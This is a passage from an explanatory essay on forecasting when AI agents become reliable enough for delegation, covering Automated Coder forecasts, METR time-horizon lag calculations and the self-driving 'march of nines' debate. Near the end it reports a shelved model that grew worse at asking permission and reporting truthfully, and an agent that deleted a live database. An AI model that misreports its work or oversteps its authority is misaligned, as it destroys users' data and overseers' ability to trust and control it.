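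The AI Futures Project has the most detailed model. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. A later milestone, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, must be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is closer to a general-purpose agent but requires more skill than most delegated work.

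In August the AI Futures Project reported slightly earlier dates. A third forecaster there gave the Automated Coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. All these dates assume that companies go as fast as the technology allows, with no government slowing them down.

The group now relies most on how much AI speeds up programming. Kokotajlo estimates that programmers at AI companies work twice as fast with AI, a gain of 1 over working without it. An Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast, a gain of 19. If the gain doubles every five months, it will take 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, to grow from 1 to 19, which gives a date of spring 2028. Two other methods, based on time horizons and company revenue, gave similar dates. That agreement is mildly reassuring, but the forecasters chose the inputs to all three methods and acknowledge that their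 existing views may have influenced their choices.

The time-horizon method is particularly fragile. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) says that changing one input, which determines whether each doubling comes faster than the last, can move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses 8 inputs instead of 33. The 99% in its title is the share of AI research and development that AI would do, not a success rate.

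An Automated Coder wouldn't have to be highly reliable either. A company could value AI more than its engineers even if those engineers still checked every change the AI made. Kokotajlo assumes that an Automated Coder needs a time horizon of one year at an 80% success rate, but most unattended work requires a much higher success rate.

### If reliability follows capability

METR expects horizons at 99% and other high success rates to grow much as they have at 50% and 80%. In its original data the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213, as Ord (2025) notes in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*. If the pattern holds, reliability arrives on its own after a delay, and the delay is easy to calculate:

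lag = doubling time × log₂(50% horizon ÷ 99% horizon)

With a constant hazard, the 50% horizon is 69 times as long as the 99% horizon, so the 99% horizon has to double 6.1 times to reach today's 50% horizon. At METR's rate since 2023, one doubling every 4.3 months, this would take about 26 months. Under the Weibull curve with a shape of 0.6, in which the hazard falls as tasks get longer, the ratio is about 1,160, which requires 10.2 doublings, or about 44 months. If the best agents finish a job half the time today, the best agents would finish it 99% of the time in about February 2029 with a constant hazard, or in about August 2030 under the Weibull curve.

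The lag is proportional to the doubling time.

| Doubling time | Lag, constant hazard | Lag, Weibull with shape 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9 months (METR's trend since 2024) | 18 months | 30 months |
| 4.3 months (since 2023) | 26 months | 44 months |
| 7 months (since 2019) | 43 months | 71 months |

The middle row has reasonable support. METR gives a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time, which would make the lag 21 to 32 months with a constant hazard or 36 to 54 months with the Weibull. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a separate analysis of the same data, also found a doubling time of 4.3 months. The Weibull shape parameter is less certain. *On Economics of A(S)I Agents* gives a range of 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models, and at 0.9 the Weibull lag is only 29 months.

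The calculation assumes that the doubling time stays constant for years, although AI could speed up its own development or companies could run short of money for computing power. It also assumes that the curve keeps its shape as models improve and remains accurate at 99%. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) provides some evidence that the shape is stable, because a logistic curve with one slope for all models predicted unseen results better than one with a separate slope for each. With a shared slope, the ratio between any two horizons is the same for every model. But nobody has tested the curve at 99%, and if agents fail 1% of tasks however easy they are, further doublings will not make them 99% reliable on long tasks.

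Finally, the work has to resemble METR's tasks. Earlier METR research found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for work that depends on seeing and using a screen. If that difference persisted, such work would reach the same horizon 23 to 29 months later. Screen-based agents have improved quickly since then, so the difference may now be smaller.

### The self-driving comparison

Karpathy expects reliability to take much more work, as it has for self-driving cars. Carnegie Mellon University had a truck that drove itself in 1986. In about 2014, Karpathy rode around Palo Alto in an early Waymo car that drove perfectly, and he thought the technology was very close. More than a decade later, driverless cars still served only some places and relied on remote staff.

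He calls the work in between a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has its first nine, one that works 99% of the time has its second, and each further nine takes as much work as the one before. He said his team at Tesla got through two or three nines in five years. Narayanan and Kapoor, two of the Princeton researchers who measured agents' reliability, have a similar view of the step from 99% to 99.9%. They found that reliability had improved only slightly over two years.

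Patel objected that developers of self-driving cars spent much of that time on basic perception and common sense, which large language models now supply. Moving an AI system into a new kind of office work might therefore be like moving a working self-driving car to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. He added that running another copy of a model is much cheaper than building another car. Karpathy agreed about the cost but doubted that the models' general abilities were as complete as Patel suggested.

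Karpathy also argued that important software needs as much care as driving, because one flaw could leak the personal details of hundreds of millions of people. Patel estimated that human drivers make a mistake about once every seven years, and most office work doesn't need such a low error rate.

The comparison with driving is too pessimistic about when agents become useful. An agent that completes 62.5% of its errands can save time if its user can check the results easily, whereas a car that completes 62.5% of its journeys safely is worthless. Developers can therefore sell agents and learn from their failures long before the agents are reliable. The comparison works better for unattended payments and messages. It may be too optimistic for a general-purpose agent, since driving is one task and nobody can list all the tasks people do on computers.

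Karpathy suspected that self-driving car companies with remote staff had not removed the driver but "moved them to somewhere where you can’t see them", although he admitted that he didn't know the details of Waymo's system. Meta similarly tested having people out of the user's sight make phone calls for Muse.

### Testing both views

The two sides agree more than they seem to about how long each nine takes. If horizons double at a steady rate, each further nine, meaning a tenfold cut in failures on a given task, always takes the same time. At 4.3 months per doubling, that time is about 14 months if the hazard is constant and 24 months under the Weibull model. At Tesla, two or three nines took five years, or 20 to 30 months each.

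In METR's view, developers add nines of reliability by making better models, but Karpathy thinks people also have to find and fix the failures in each kind of work.

METR's data support its view for self-contained tasks, at least up to an 80% success rate, and so do the results of Humanity's First Exam. But in the Princeton tests, new models were often no better than older ones at recognising their own wrong answers.

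The clearest evidence that agents don't automatically become more trustworthy as they become more capable is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved. It got better at finishing difficult tasks but worse at asking permission and reporting truthfully. A model's time horizon could rise while these two behaviors got worse. Developers have also had to fix such problems separately, as Replit did after its agent deleted a live database.

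As agents become more capable, they will probably keep getting better at well-specified tasks, but they may not get better at knowing when to ask or staying within their authority. Delegation requires all three, so the lag of 26 to 44 months is a better guide to when agents will do well-specified tasks reliably than to when people can stop supervising them.

### Why forecasters disagree about the same data

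Forecasters disagree in large part because they have different success rates in mind. Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of about 16 hours in April 2026. If horizons have kept doubling every 4.3 months since then and continue to do so, the best agents reach each success rate on an eight-hour task on the following dates.

| Success rate | Constant hazard | Weibull with shape 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
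| 50% | Before April 2026 | Before April 2026 |
| 80% | July 2026 | November 2026 |
| 99% | February 2028 | July 2029 |
| 99.9% | April 2029 | July 2031 |

Two people could accept all of METR's measurements and still name dates five years apart.

Another possible threshold is human performance. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* measures the longest tasks on which a model is more reliable than the people METR timed. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months and would reach human level in about 2026 or 2027. But this standard is probably too low, because an employer would expect more from someone already doing the job. In METR's original data, people succeeded at only about half of 90-minute tasks, and METR says they often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty.

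Forecasters also differ in the kind of work they have in mind. A date based on programming is little help in predicting when an agent could plan a wedding, and for some work a time horizon may not be meaningful. OpenAI found that the price of freelance programming jobs, which should roughly reflect the hours they take, didn't predict whether its models would succeed at them.

They also allow for different amounts of supervision. Gates's assistant could ask its user questions all day and still meet his description, but an employee who did so would soon lose the job. METR warns that doubling the time horizon doesn't double the amount of work people can hand over, because the remaining failures may be more complicated and take longer to fix. It is also unclear whether an agent with a three-year horizon could replace a person on a three-year project alone or only with regular feedback from a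 manager. METR's tasks involve no conversation with a person, so its data can't show which.
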